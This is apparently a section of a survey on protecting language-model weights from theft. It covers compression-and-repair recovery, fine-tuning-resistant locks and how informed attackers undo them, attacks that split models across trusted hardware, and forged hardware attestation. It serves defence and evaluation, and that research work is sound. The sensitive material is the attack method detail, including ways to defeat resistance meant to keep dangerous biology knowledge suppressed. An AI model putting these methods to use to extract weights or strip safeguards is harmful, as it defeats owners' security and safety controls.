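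The researchers measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and with the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. The last column applies the recovered-share formula to the exam scores:

| Qwen2-1.5B | MMLU | Loss on web text | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 3.28 | |
| 2.03 bits per weight, repaired | 55.5 | 3.33 | 97% |
| 1.15 bits per weight, repaired | 54.9 | 3.69 | 95% |
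| 0.58 bits per weight, repaired | 48.4 | 4.27 | 74% |
| Random weights, same training | 25.6 | 6.07 | 0% |

(The published table seems to have its labels reversed, and calls the version with the fewest bits "low compression". The bits per weight are the safer guide.)

In the random-weights row, a fresh network trained on the same billion tokens still scored at chance on the exam, so almost all of the repaired model's knowledge came from the stolen weights.

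The exam score somewhat overstates how well the repair worked. Measured by loss, the recovered share is 85% instead of 95%. The original model's loss of 3.28 means it was about as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones. For the repaired model at 1.15 bits per weight, the equivalent number was 40.

The repair took about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. One Nvidia A100 chip running at half its top speed would need roughly 16 hours to do this. The original training would have taken the same chip about 13 years, not counting failed attempts.

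With less training, the thief recovers less. Brown and colleagues also compressed Qwen2-7B, but repaired it on only 50 million tokens. Its exam score, originally 70.5, recovered to 65.5 at 3.01 bits per weight and 48.5 at 1.5 bits. Random weights scored 27.4, so the repaired models regained 88% and 49% of the original's lead over random weights. Qwen2-7B probably did worse than the smaller model because it got a twentieth of the repair data, not because of its size. In separate measurements, the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights was easier to compress than the one with 8 billion. These measurements only compared the weights before and after compression. Nobody repaired the compressed models or tested their answers.

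Compression helps the thief because it stores the closest approximation it can, so each damaged weight still contains some information about the original. A properly encrypted model gives him no such help, so the table's row for random weights is the best guide to how well he could restore it.

Brown and colleagues also tested a defence that is closer to a lock. Part of a language model's calculation uses two tables of weights, called queries and keys, and only their product affects the result. A server can multiply one table by a secret matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse, which changes all the numbers but not the model's behaviour. If the server picks a new matrix at regular intervals, a thief who copies the model in pieces over several weeks gets pieces that don't fit together. However, the tables' product stays the same, so the thief can use a standard decomposition of it to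 convert every piece to the same fixed form.

The thief still has to turn the converted tables into working ones. The researchers put one converted layer from a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model into a smaller, intact Qwen model and trained only the connection between them. It worked again after a few dozen training steps. When they converted every layer and trained the whole model at once, recovery was much harder. A thief therefore gains a lot from having some working parts around the one he is repairing. This gives owners a reason not to leave many layers unlocked, but a thief can also get working parts from an open model of the same family.

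### What decides whether recovery works

Whether a thief can restore the model depends mostly on what the locked weights still contain. The two extremes are a properly encrypted file, which is unusable without the key, and a trigger lock, which leaves a complete classifier in the file that works only when the input contains a secret pattern. The patch lock described earlier spoils an image model by replacing one number per class in the last layer. In a ten-class model, a thief could ignore the patch and relearn those ten numbers, and a few dozen labelled pictures may be enough. A language model locked with a wake phrase has learned to refuse when the phrase is absent, but it keeps its knowledge, so fine-tuning it on ordinary questions and answers would probably undo the refusals.

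Shuffling and sign flips lie in between, because the thief has all the weights and lacks only the key. The 48 numbers in a 4×4 block have about 2²⁰³ possible orders, so the key contains about 203 bits of information. A label chosen from ten classes supplies at most 3.3 bits, so the thief needs at least 62 labelled pictures. The realistic number is perhaps a few hundred, since even the right key gives some wrong answers. The thief with 500 pictures therefore probably had enough information to identify the right order, but he had no method of finding it and reached only 38%.

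Ciphers depend on the same gap. A few known pairs of plain and encrypted text are usually enough to determine the key, but nobody knows a practical way to work it out from them. Many model locks are weaker because a thief can tell when his key is improving. Their owners rely on thieves not finding a better search method, and Li and colleagues found one for HPNN.

Brown and colleagues repaired a general language model with a small amount of public text, so for such models it matters little how much of the owner's training data a thief has. Compute limits the thief more than data does, but the repair took only a small fraction of the compute used for the original training.

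A test that compares the locked model only with a network trained from scratch may overstate how much the stolen weights help the thief, because he could fine-tune an open model on his data instead. The weights help him only to the extent that they give better results than the best free model he could start from.

A convincing test would report all four values at several data shares, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, along with the computation spent on each. It would train the from-scratch network as carefully as the locked one, repeat each run several times, and include a run that starts from an open model. The mock thief would know how the lock works and keep training until it stopped helping. He would rescale or replace weights of implausible size, repair the layers one at a time, and train both without a key and with a made-up one. He would also search for the real key before fine-tuning, and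 query a working copy if customers can get one.

The test also needs a control to show that the thief is competent. The researchers can give him a model with a deliberately weak lock, such as a scrambled last layer, and check that he restores it almost completely. If he can't, his failure against the real lock doesn't show that the lock is strong.

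## Models built to be expensive to retrain

A thief can defeat many key locks by training the locked model until it works again. Some researchers therefore try to make the training expensive. Their models run normally for anyone who has the file, so this kind of defence, a retraining lock, does not stop a thief who wants to use the model as it is. It only takes effect when somebody tries to adapt the model.

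Making a model expensive to retrain hinders only a thief who needs to train it, for instance to remove its refusals or teach it a specialty. This might include a thief who compresses the weights to smuggle them out and then has to repair the model with more training. In the cost inequality, this defense raises only F, the cost of adaptation.

The literature uses "model locking" both for key locks, such as Gao and colleagues' ModelLock, and for resistance to fine-tuning, as in the papers discussed here.

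### How to measure the resistance

In work at Apple, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define a successful lock by two conditions. Let f be the original model and g the locked one. For every task and every target level of performance p,

L(g) < L(f) + ε

C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p)

L is the model's error on the task, and ε is the loss of quality that the owner will tolerate. C is the fewest GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics chip) needed to bring a model to level p, including any failed attempts to find good training settings. The locking factor κ is how many times more GPU-hours the thief needs because of the lock. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, the thief has all the weights and knows the method, and lacks only the owner's private information.

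An experiment can't establish κ, because C refers to the cheapest of all possible procedures and researchers can only try some of them. A measured factor of 10 could fall to 2 if somebody finds a better attack.

The definition also assumes that the thief can't afford to pretrain an equivalent model or distill one, because no lock could stop a thief who can do either. A thief who can pretrain an equivalent model doesn't need the stolen file. Changing the weights can't prevent distillation either, because the lock is supposed to leave the model's answers intact, and distillation needs only those answers. If distillation costs D, the thief can distill the locked model and adapt the copy, so adaptation never has to cost more than about D + C(f → p).

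### Different weights, same answers

Many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers, so an owner can look for a set that is harder to train. An early attempt, *MIMOSANET* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019), splits neurons of a finished network in two and solves equations for new weights that keep the outputs the same but differ enormously in size. It also adds decoy neurons whose effects cancel out.

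Their ordinary digit classifier lost at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy when they changed its weights at random by up to 5%. The altered network's accuracy began to drop with changes of about one part in ten million, and changes of less than 1% reduced it to 10%, no better than guessing. Further training ruined it too. This fragility is also a problem for the owner, because storing weights in 16 bits, as is common for language models, rounds them by much more than one part in ten million.

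Szentannai and colleagues also tried to imitate the network's hidden layers using random inputs. The imitations reached at most 71% accuracy with nine added neurons and at most 17% with more. This is a weak test because a thief could instead imitate the network's final answers to real digits, which the added neurons don't change.

An informed thief can undo this kind of change, as simple rescaling shows. If a ReLU neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, a positive input x produces 6x. If the owner divides the first weight by 100 and multiplies the second by 100, the weights become 0.02 and 300, but the output is still 6x.

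The model is now much harder to train. At x = 1, raising the incoming weight by 0.01 used to raise the output by 0.03, and now raises it by 3. With squared error, the curvature in that weight is twice the square of the outgoing weight, so the curvature grows from 18 to 180,000. The largest safe step size for the incoming weight is therefore 10,000 times smaller, and at that step size the outgoing weight hardly moves.

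The thief can see that the two weights are badly out of proportion. He rescales them until they are equal, which gives √6 ≈ 2.45 for both. He gets this pair whatever factor the owner chose. He can't work out from it that the original weights were 2 and 3, but he doesn't need them, because the balanced pair computes the same function and trains normally.

The same reasoning applies to the moving-target defence that Brown and colleagues tested, in which a server keeps multiplying the query and key tables by new secret matrices. (Buck Shlegeris proposed the idea in 2023.) If Q and K are the tables, the layer depends only on their product P = QᵀK. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, writes P as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ stretches or shrinks each direction. Sakamoto and colleagues describe a standard form that splits the stretch evenly. In this notation the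 thief sets

Q* = Σ^½Uᵀ and K* = Σ^½Vᵀ

Multiplying these gives Q*ᵀK* = UΣVᵀ = P, so the new tables work immediately. They don't depend on the secret matrix, except for signs, which the thief can choose by a fixed rule.

Brown and colleagues used a different conversion, which turns the product into Σ alone and leaves traces of the secret matrix in the tables. This is probably why they had to retrain the converted layers. Models that encode word positions by rotating queries and keys, such as Qwen's, allow fewer secret matrices, and the thief would have to adapt the calculation to these models. Brown and colleagues also tried adding noise to the weights. The noise increased the error of the thief's decomposition by nearly 50% and lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, but they expect a sophisticated thief to filter it out.

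*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecDef, which makes a model slow to retrain without changing its answers. It takes the largest singular values of selected weight matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs), multiplies them by a large number, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the effect. Retraining then has to proceed in tiny steps. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of an open model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds.

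Rosati and colleagues then proved that an informed attacker can restore fast training for a broad class of such methods, including theirs, if he accepts a proportionally larger model. For example, he can spread a 10,000-fold stretch over two layers that each stretch 100-fold. SpecDef's inserted layer is even easier to undo, because multiplying it by the altered table next to it gives back the original table. Rosati and colleagues still think these methods could help slow down people who misuse a model by accident, but someone who steals a model is unlikely to be in that group.

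### Searching for weights that resist training

An owner can also search for weights that keep the model's quality but are as hard as possible to train. Sakamoto and colleagues call this self-defeating, because the owner must use optimisation to find weights at which optimisation fails. They tried it on a small digit classifier with 29 reward strengths and three learning rates, rewarding either distance from the original weights or high curvature. No run scored high on either measure while preserving the network's behaviour, although the rescaling trick shows that such weights exist.

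This evidence comes from one small network and two simple measures, so it isn't a proof. The owner can also spend far more on the search than the thief can on undoing its result. But results on larger models are also discouraging. Rosati and colleagues tested several methods that suppress a language model's knowledge of dangerous biology and are meant to resist retraining. One method, TAR, looked strong at the lowest learning rate, where the model's score on a biology exam rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 training steps. At ten times that learning rate, the score reached 64% after about 66 steps.

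Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, build resistance to fine-tuning into the model from the start. After a short warm-up, they select 70% of the weights and train only those, leaving the others at their random starting values. They publish all the weights but keep the selection secret. Someone who fine-tunes the model without knowing the selection also changes the untrained weights, which the rest of the model has learned to rely on.

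In an experiment on a language model with 1.1 billion weights, the protected model judged the sentiment of 76% of sentences correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 83% for a normally trained model. On a test of whether a passage answers a question, the protected model scored 64% and the normally trained one 79%.

Wang and colleagues say that the method preserves the model's original ability, but both models scored about 50% on these two-way tests before fine-tuning. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that scores this close to guessing can't show whether the protected model lost any ability. The protected model may have learned less in pretraining because 30% of its weights never changed, and a weaker model would also do worse after fine-tuning. Giving authorised users the secret selection only partly restored performance after fine-tuning, which fits this explanation.

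### DLR-Lock

DLR-Lock, a method by Sakamoto and colleagues, relies on a difference between running a network and training it. A computer running a network can discard each intermediate result as soon as the next layer has used it. Training requires working backwards through the layers, so the computer has to store those results or recalculate them.

Each block of a language model contains an MLP, a wide pair of layers that processes every token separately. DLR-Lock replaces it with a long chain of thin layers:

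hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢ Uᵢ σ(Vᵢ · norm(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the list of d numbers that represents a token after i layers. The function norm brings the list to a standard scale, Vᵢ reduces it to r numbers, σ applies a nonlinear function to them, and Uᵢ expands them back to d numbers. The multiplier αᵢ sets how much the layer adds to the list.

In Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion weights, d is 1,024 and r is 32. Each thin layer has 2 × 1,024 × 32 = 65,536 main weights, so a chain of 141 layers has about as many as the MLP it replaces. With 28 blocks, the locked model has 3,948 thin layers.

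The owner creates the chains by distillation, first training each one to imitate its own MLP. Small errors add up across the model, so the owner then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions.

A thief who retrains the model on 8,192 tokens at once has to store at least one list of 1,024 numbers for each token at each thin layer. At two bytes per number, this takes 66 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory in total. Freezing the chains and training only the rest of the model still requires this storage, because the training signal has to pass through the chains. Training the chains as well requires about three times as much.

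The thief can save memory with a standard technique: keeping only some of the intermediate results and recalculating the others when he needs them. In one test, this reduced the locked model's peak memory to 31.8 gigabytes, below the unlocked model's 37.6, so a memory shortage alone would not stop him. Recalculating adds about a third more arithmetic, but it increases the running time by more than a third because graphics chips are slow at long sequences of small operations.

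### What fine-tuning costs the thief

Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the locked and unlocked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia articles with four learning rates. The locked model never matched the unlocked model's best result, and it needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its own best as the unlocked model needed to reach the same quality. Recalculation adds a third to the computation, which brings the total to 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4 times as much. They call this a minimum, but it only applies to a thief who fine-tunes the locked model directly with settings like theirs.

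Training the locked model took 109 times as much GPU time as training the unlocked one. This is an upper bound, because it comes from unoptimised software that also runs the locked model slowly. With a standard compiler, each training step on the locked model took 5.26 times as long as on the unlocked one, instead of 24 times. Multiplying 5.26 by 4.8 gives a factor of about 25, which is probably closer to the increase in GPU time that a competent thief would face.

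Even a large κ may not deter theft, because it multiplies a small cost. In the earlier example of a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens cost 1/20,000 as much as the original training. A lock that made this fine-tuning 109 times more expensive would raise its cost to about 0.5% of the original training cost, so the thief would still save almost the whole cost of building the model.

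The factor also varies with the task. Sakamoto and colleagues trained three models of their own from scratch and locked them. The table shows how many times as much training the locked versions needed to reach the same result, before counting any extra work per token:

| Material for fine-tuning | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
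| Instructions and answers | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Harmful questions and answers | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Program code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Judging sentiment | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The thief needed no extra training steps for the sentiment task, probably because the model could already separate positive from negative sentences. Each step still took longer, so training took 15 to 29 times as long with unoptimised software. The definition requires κ to hold for every task, so the easiest tasks determine its value.

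The length of the chains does not seem to cause the slower learning. When Sakamoto and colleagues locked their 1.7-billion-weight model with chains of different lengths, it learned equally badly with 142 layers and with a single one. They attribute the poor learning to the mismatch between the new layers and the original design. The replacement layers may instead train poorly because they were trained on so little data, about 3 billion tokens over both phases of distillation, compared with 140 billion for the original model. Replacing the MLPs with new ones of the original design, trained on equally little data, would show which explanation is right.

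### Converting the model back

The thief's best response is to reverse the distillation. He copies the weights that the lock left unchanged and trains ordinary MLPs to imitate the chains. He can then fine-tune the resulting model with the usual amount of compute.

Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-0.6B. The smallest run that reached their best range of quality took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 6.3 × 10¹⁸ for locking the model. That run would take about 13 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip at half its top speed. These figures exclude running the locked model, which would add time.

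They describe this as a considerable amount of computation, about a fifth of what a common rule recommends for training a model of this size. But developers often train small models for much longer than the rule recommends. Sakamoto and colleagues trained their own model of the same size on 140 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. The conversion would take only 1.5% of that.

Converting the locked model also took about 50 times as much computation as one fine-tuning run on the unlocked model. If fine-tuning the locked model takes 6.4 times the normal computation, a thief who converts it first saves 5.4 normal runs on each task, and by the tenth task he has used less computation in total. With the factor of 25 for GPU time, that would happen by about the third task. If one thief posts the converted model online, everyone else can fine-tune it as if it had never been locked.

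Sakamoto and colleagues argue that the thief is at a disadvantage because he lacks the owner's data. They measured this with perplexity, which is effectively the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With about four times the computation of the run above, conversion reached a perplexity of 15.2 using the data they had used to lock the model, compared with 15.7 using cleaned public web text and 16.05 using raw web text. Lacking the owner's data therefore put the thief at only a small disadvantage.

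The thief also can't tell when he has finished. The chains adjust to each other's errors in the second phase of locking, so a single chain may no longer behave like any ordinary MLP. Quality was still improving at the largest budget tested, so a full recovery would require more than the figures above. But the thieves in these tests started with random MLPs. If the stolen model descends from an open one, a thief could start with the open model's MLPs, which are probably close to what he needs.

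Low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small add-ons, worked less well for the thief. It reached a loss of 2.64 on the Wikipedia text, compared with 2.50 for full fine-tuning of the locked model and 2.34 for the unlocked one. Sakamoto and colleagues did not test converting only some of the blocks. They ran all these attacks on their own lock, and outsiders with a reason to break it might find better ones.

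### What the lock costs everyone else

The locked models answer fewer questions correctly. On MMLU, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, the version with 1.7 billion weights from 55.4% to 48.5%, and the one with 8 billion from 73.0% to 58.1%. Few owners would accept the largest model's loss, which left it less than three points ahead of an unlocked model about a fifth of its size.

Part of the problem is that the researchers used the same 0.82 billion tokens for every model in the second phase of distillation, so the larger models got fewer tokens per weight. Tripling that phase brought the smallest model's perplexity on Wikipedia text back to its original level, although perplexity doesn't measure how well a model answers exam questions. The models the researchers trained themselves lost at most 2.9 points on any test, but they had scored no better than chance on MMLU before distillation,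 so a loss could not show up on that test.

The locked model also runs more slowly. With software written specially for the chains, the locked Qwen3-8B took 1.22 times as long as the original to read 32,768 tokens, and 5.91 times as long for a single request of 128 tokens. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the chip can do little of the work in parallel, and the slowdown on long inputs is a poor guide to the slowdown in writing.

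DLR-Lock makes fine-tuning more expensive for everyone, including a hospital or software company that has paid for the weights to adapt them. With Wang and colleagues' method, the owner can give such customers the secret selection of weights. DLR-Lock has no equivalent key, so its owner would have to give them the original model or do the fine-tuning for them. The owner also needs the original to develop the next version, and a thief who finds that copy avoids the lock.

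## Keeping the weights inside trusted hardware

An owner can encrypt a model's weights so that only one particular chip can decrypt them. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't run or retrain the model. The weights are harder to protect while the model is running, because a processor can only calculate with decrypted numbers. Confidential computing tries to protect data during this stage as well by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator.

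### From start-up to answer

Suppose an owner wants to run a model on a server in somebody else's building. A typical system works in five steps.

1. **Measured start-up.** Before each piece of software starts, the piece before it calculates its hash and adds this to a running record: Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(codeᵢ)), where ‖ joins two strings. If anyone alters a driver, every later value of M changes, and no later program can restore the expected one.
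2. **Attestation.** The chip signs the final value of M together with a random number that the owner has just sent. The signing key never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer certifies that it belongs to a genuine one. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement.
3. **Key release.** The owner's key server checks the signature and compares M with the value for the approved software. If they match, it sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this TEE can open it.
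4. **Decryption.** The TEE decrypts the weights into its protected memory.
5. **Inference.** Users send encrypted questions. The TEE decrypts them, runs the model and encrypts the answers.

A large language model also needs a graphics chip (GPU), so the protection has to cover the main processor (CPU), the GPU and the connection between them. Nvidia's recent GPUs contain a root of trust, a built-in circuit that verifies the GPU's firmware before the operating system can communicate with it (Red Hat, 2026). According to ACM Queue, Nvidia's H100 encrypts everything it writes outside its protected memory. Intel offers a service that checks the CPU and the GPU in one procedure (Intel, 2026).

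The GPU is still only as trustworthy as the CPU beside it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's design, notes that the protected virtual machine on the CPU has full rights to configure the GPU.

Attestation identifies the software but can't show that it is safe. If the approved program has a bug that writes parts of its memory to a log, the chip will still correctly report that the approved program is running while the weights leak out.

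### Binding a model to one device

Phones, cameras and cars often run models without a connection to the owner's servers, so the device must hold or produce the key. The usual solution is a secure module, a small protected circuit that stores a key unique to the device. The owner encrypts each copy of the model for one device, so the file will not work on another.

An attacker can find a key stored on a device even when the device is switched off. Pan and colleagues, whose chip-bound encryption was discussed with the fine-tuning tests, avoid storing the key by using a physically unclonable function (PUF). This is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can control or copy. Their circuit has two signals that should never both be 1. Small wiring delays make them overlap briefly, which produces a pulse. The circuit outputs a 1 if the pulse is strong enough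 and a 0 otherwise. Many such circuits together produce a key. The owner sends the encrypted model with a challenge, which is an input to the PUF, and the device regenerates the key from the PUF's response.

Heat and changes in voltage can flip some of the bits, and a cipher needs the exact key. Pan and colleagues therefore add an error-correcting code. If any two valid codewords differ in at least d places, the decoder can correct

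r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

errors, so d = 10 allows four. They also rearrange the bits, because a disturbance tends to damage several neighbouring ones and the code copes better with scattered errors.

The correction requires helper data, which the paper describes as the encoded key in rearranged order. If a device stored it in that form without further protection, a thief could decode the key without using the PUF. The owner also has to know each device's key to encrypt a model for it, so a thief could still steal the keys from the owner. The PUF does not protect the weights once the device has decrypted them.

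In *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) present EdgePro, a method meant to reduce how much the device has to protect. EdgePro selects a few random neurons in each layer. During training, it fixes their outputs at secret values for the half of the data with correct labels and leaves them free for the half with wrong labels. The finished model works only if the device sets the chosen neurons to the secret values and scales each layer by a secret factor. The device has to encrypt only these "passwords", not the whole model. The researchers report that accuracy falls by about 1% and that EdgePro adds only 60% as much running time as the best earlier methods do.

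EdgePro assumes a thief who can read the device's memory at any time. That is realistic for a phone but hard to reconcile with the method, because the passwords must enter the calculation whenever the model runs. A locked neuron also gives the same output for every input, so it should stand out to anyone who compares the model's internal values for a few different pictures. EdgePro therefore needs hardware that hides the calculation as well as the passwords.

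### Splitting the model

Running the whole model in a TEE is slow on small devices, because the TEE has little memory and can't use the GPU. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) put the slowdown at up to 50 times. Many researchers have therefore proposed running only the most sensitive layers in the TEE and the rest on the GPU, assuming the exposed layers reveal little on their own.

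Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on five published designs. In their attack, the attacker downloads a public pretrained model with the same architecture as the protected one, copies the exposed weights into it, and keeps the public weights where the TEE hides the real ones. The attacker then queries the protected model, which returns only its final label for each input, and trains the combined model on those labels. The number of queries is less than 1% of the size of the training set.

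The table shows the accuracy of the thief's model when the target was ResNet18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the recovered share, which is the accuracy the thief gains compared with attacking a fully shielded model, divided by the accuracy he would gain if nothing were shielded.

| Inside the TEE | Thief's accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
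| Nothing | 95.91% | 100% |
| The first four layers | 93.94% | 97% |
| A random 20% of layers | 92.61% | 96% |
| ReLU layers, with the exposed weights scrambled | 91.58% | 94% |
| The largest 1% of weights and the ReLU layers | 89.92% | 92% |
| The last layer | 87.55% | 89% |
| The whole model | 19.88% | 0% |

Across three networks and four image datasets, the thief's accuracy against the five designs averaged 3.76 to 4.28 times his accuracy against a fully shielded model. With no shielding, the ratio was also 4.28. The design that scrambled its exposed weights did no better than no shielding, because the thief could recover 95% of those weights by comparing them with the public model.

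The fully shielded result may be too low. A good public network trained on even a few dozen labelled pictures per class should probably get well past 20% on ten classes. Better training by the thief would shrink the ratios, but the split designs would still protect the model poorly, because they let him nearly match the original's accuracy.

The designs fail because the owner also starts from a public model and then trains all of it on private data. The private knowledge ends up in every layer, and the few hidden layers are close enough to their public versions for a thief to repair them. Putting more layers in the TEE helps only when it holds nearly everything. To match the security of full shielding, four of the designs had to move 82% to 95% of the computation inside on average, and the amount varied unpredictably with the network and the data. (The fifth, which scrambles its weights,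 has no adjustable share.)

### Separating the private part before training

Zhang and colleagues' fix, TEESlice, reverses the order. The owner leaves the public network unchanged and adds small private layers, called slices, the only parts trained on private data. The method starts with many slices, then repeatedly removes those that contribute least and retrains the rest. The slices run in the TEE, along with simple operations such as ReLU, while the GPU does the heavy computation with public weights that anyone can download.

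The intermediate results that pass through the GPU could still give something away, so the TEE hides them with random masks. Let h be the number it wants to process, r a random number, and p a prime. The GPU receives

hₑ = (h + r) mod p

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Because the GPU's layers are linear, the TEE can subtract the effect of r afterwards. Suppose a layer multiplies by 3, with h = 5, r = 98 and p = 101. The GPU sees 103 mod 101 = 2 and returns 6. The TEE subtracts 3 × 98 = 294 and gets −288, which leaves a remainder of 15, the correct answer.

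This assumes 3 × 98 is already known. In a real network, calculating the effect of the mask takes as much arithmetic as the layer itself, and each mask can be used only once. Zhang and colleagues let the TEE or the model's provider do this calculation in advance and don't count it in the running time. A phone that runs the model only occasionally could prepare masks while idle, but a busy device would run out of them.

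TEESlice ran about 5% of the computation in the TEE on average, while the other designs needed 82% or more. The thief's accuracy was 1.23 times what it was under full shielding. It was higher in eight of the 12 tests and lower in four. In a larger comparison with up to 30,000 questions, the difference was not statistically significant. Since the exposed weights were never trained on private data, any real advantage probably comes from the public network the thief starts with.

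On a desktop computer, the protected ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 ran about eight times as fast as the same network running entirely inside the TEE, but 4.5 times slower than an unprotected one. The method is supposed to stop removing slices before accuracy falls by more than 1%, but in the published results ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 79.94% to 76.79%.

TEESlice suits a company that adapts a public model. A developer who trains a frontier model from scratch has no public part to leave outside the trusted hardware, so almost all of the model needs protection.

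### Whole models on protected GPUs

Servers no longer need to split the model, because current data-centre GPUs can run all of it in protected mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput (the amount of text processed per second) on Nvidia's H100. The loss shrank as the GPU processed more requests at once or longer ones.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports an overhead on the newer B200 of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine and published the higher figure too.

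Researchers trace the overhead of protected mode to two causes. The first is a fixed delay each time the CPU and GPU interact. If this adds half a millisecond to a ten-millisecond step, the overhead is 5%. If the server handles enough requests together for the step to take 50 milliseconds, the overhead falls to 1%. The second is encrypting traffic between GPUs, which matters most for models too large for one chip. The calculation inside each GPU runs at normal speed. Switching between models often adds more overhead, because the weights have to pass through the encrypted connection every time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier tests in which protected mode made switching slower.

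These overheads are small enough that speed is no longer a good reason to run a valuable model unprotected. It is harder to determine whether the protection works.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks on server TEEs published in 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, requires limited physical access to a server's motherboard and a device that costs less than 50 euros. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers in these two projects at $50 to $1,000.

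Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. The third, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extends WireTap to DDR5, which current servers use. It uses equipment built from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part. An outsider would struggle to get both physical access and kernel control, but a server's operator already has them.

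The attacks exploit a compromise in how the chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker can recognise repeated values without the key. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues say that the chipmakers gave up the stronger design to protect as much as a terabyte.

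The most serious result for an owner of weights is that attestation can be forged. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key behind Intel's attestation from a machine with the status "UpToDate" and could then sign false statements about what a machine was running. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs without any protection, by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. If an owner's key server relied on these statements, it would send a thief the key that decrypts the weights, and he wouldn't have to break the model's encryption or attack the GPU.

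Intel and AMD both consider such attacks out of scope. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves its earlier position on physical attacks unchanged. AMD does not plan to provide mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after its sale, could not change the memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes isn't realistic.

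The vendors' position is reasonable when the operator guards the building and keeps strangers away from the memory slots. It is much less reassuring to an owner who chose a TEE because they don't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues report that some users now verify that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or accept only listed processors in known places. When the attack became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that it had been used outside the laboratory.

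Physical security doesn't stop every attack either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret for attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, a generation that went on sale in 2021. An owner can refuse to send keys to a vulnerable generation of chips, but only after somebody has disclosed the vulnerability.

### A sealed module for weights

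A more ambitious proposal is to build hardware solely to protect model weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research about what AI security needs most. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a "secure weight module" ranked eighth.

The module would store the weights and do all the calculations within a sealed, tamper-resistant case. It would support only a fixed set of operations for running a model, with no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. One area of memory would hold the weights, which the owner could write only once. Another would hold questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections between the two would allow calculations with the weights but prevent the weights from leaving. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations,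 and the module would erase its secrets if it detected tampering.

Today's protected servers depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. A simpler device has fewer places for flaws. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that such a device can't leak in certain ways, which is impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

Banks already protect cryptographic keys in sealed devices called hardware security modules, but those keys are at most a few thousand bits long, while a large language model can fill 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 GPU has about 50 megabytes of cache on the processor and keeps the rest of its data in separate memory chips. A sealed device for model weights would therefore have to enclose those chips too, and for a frontier model it would probably need to hold many processors, with their cooling and power.

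Nobody has built such a module. Gekker and colleagues list these missing parts:

- **The accelerator:** a processor fast enough for large models that can do nothing except run them. They suggest a slowdown of less than 10% as a target.
- **The case:** a standard for resisting the best-equipped states. The existing standard for cryptographic devices, FIPS 140-3, was not written with such attackers in mind. Leading firms estimate that development would take between 18 months and four years.
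- **The interface:** a way to return useful answers while limiting what they reveal about the weights. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a key-storage device can safely offer, and AI has no comparable body of research.
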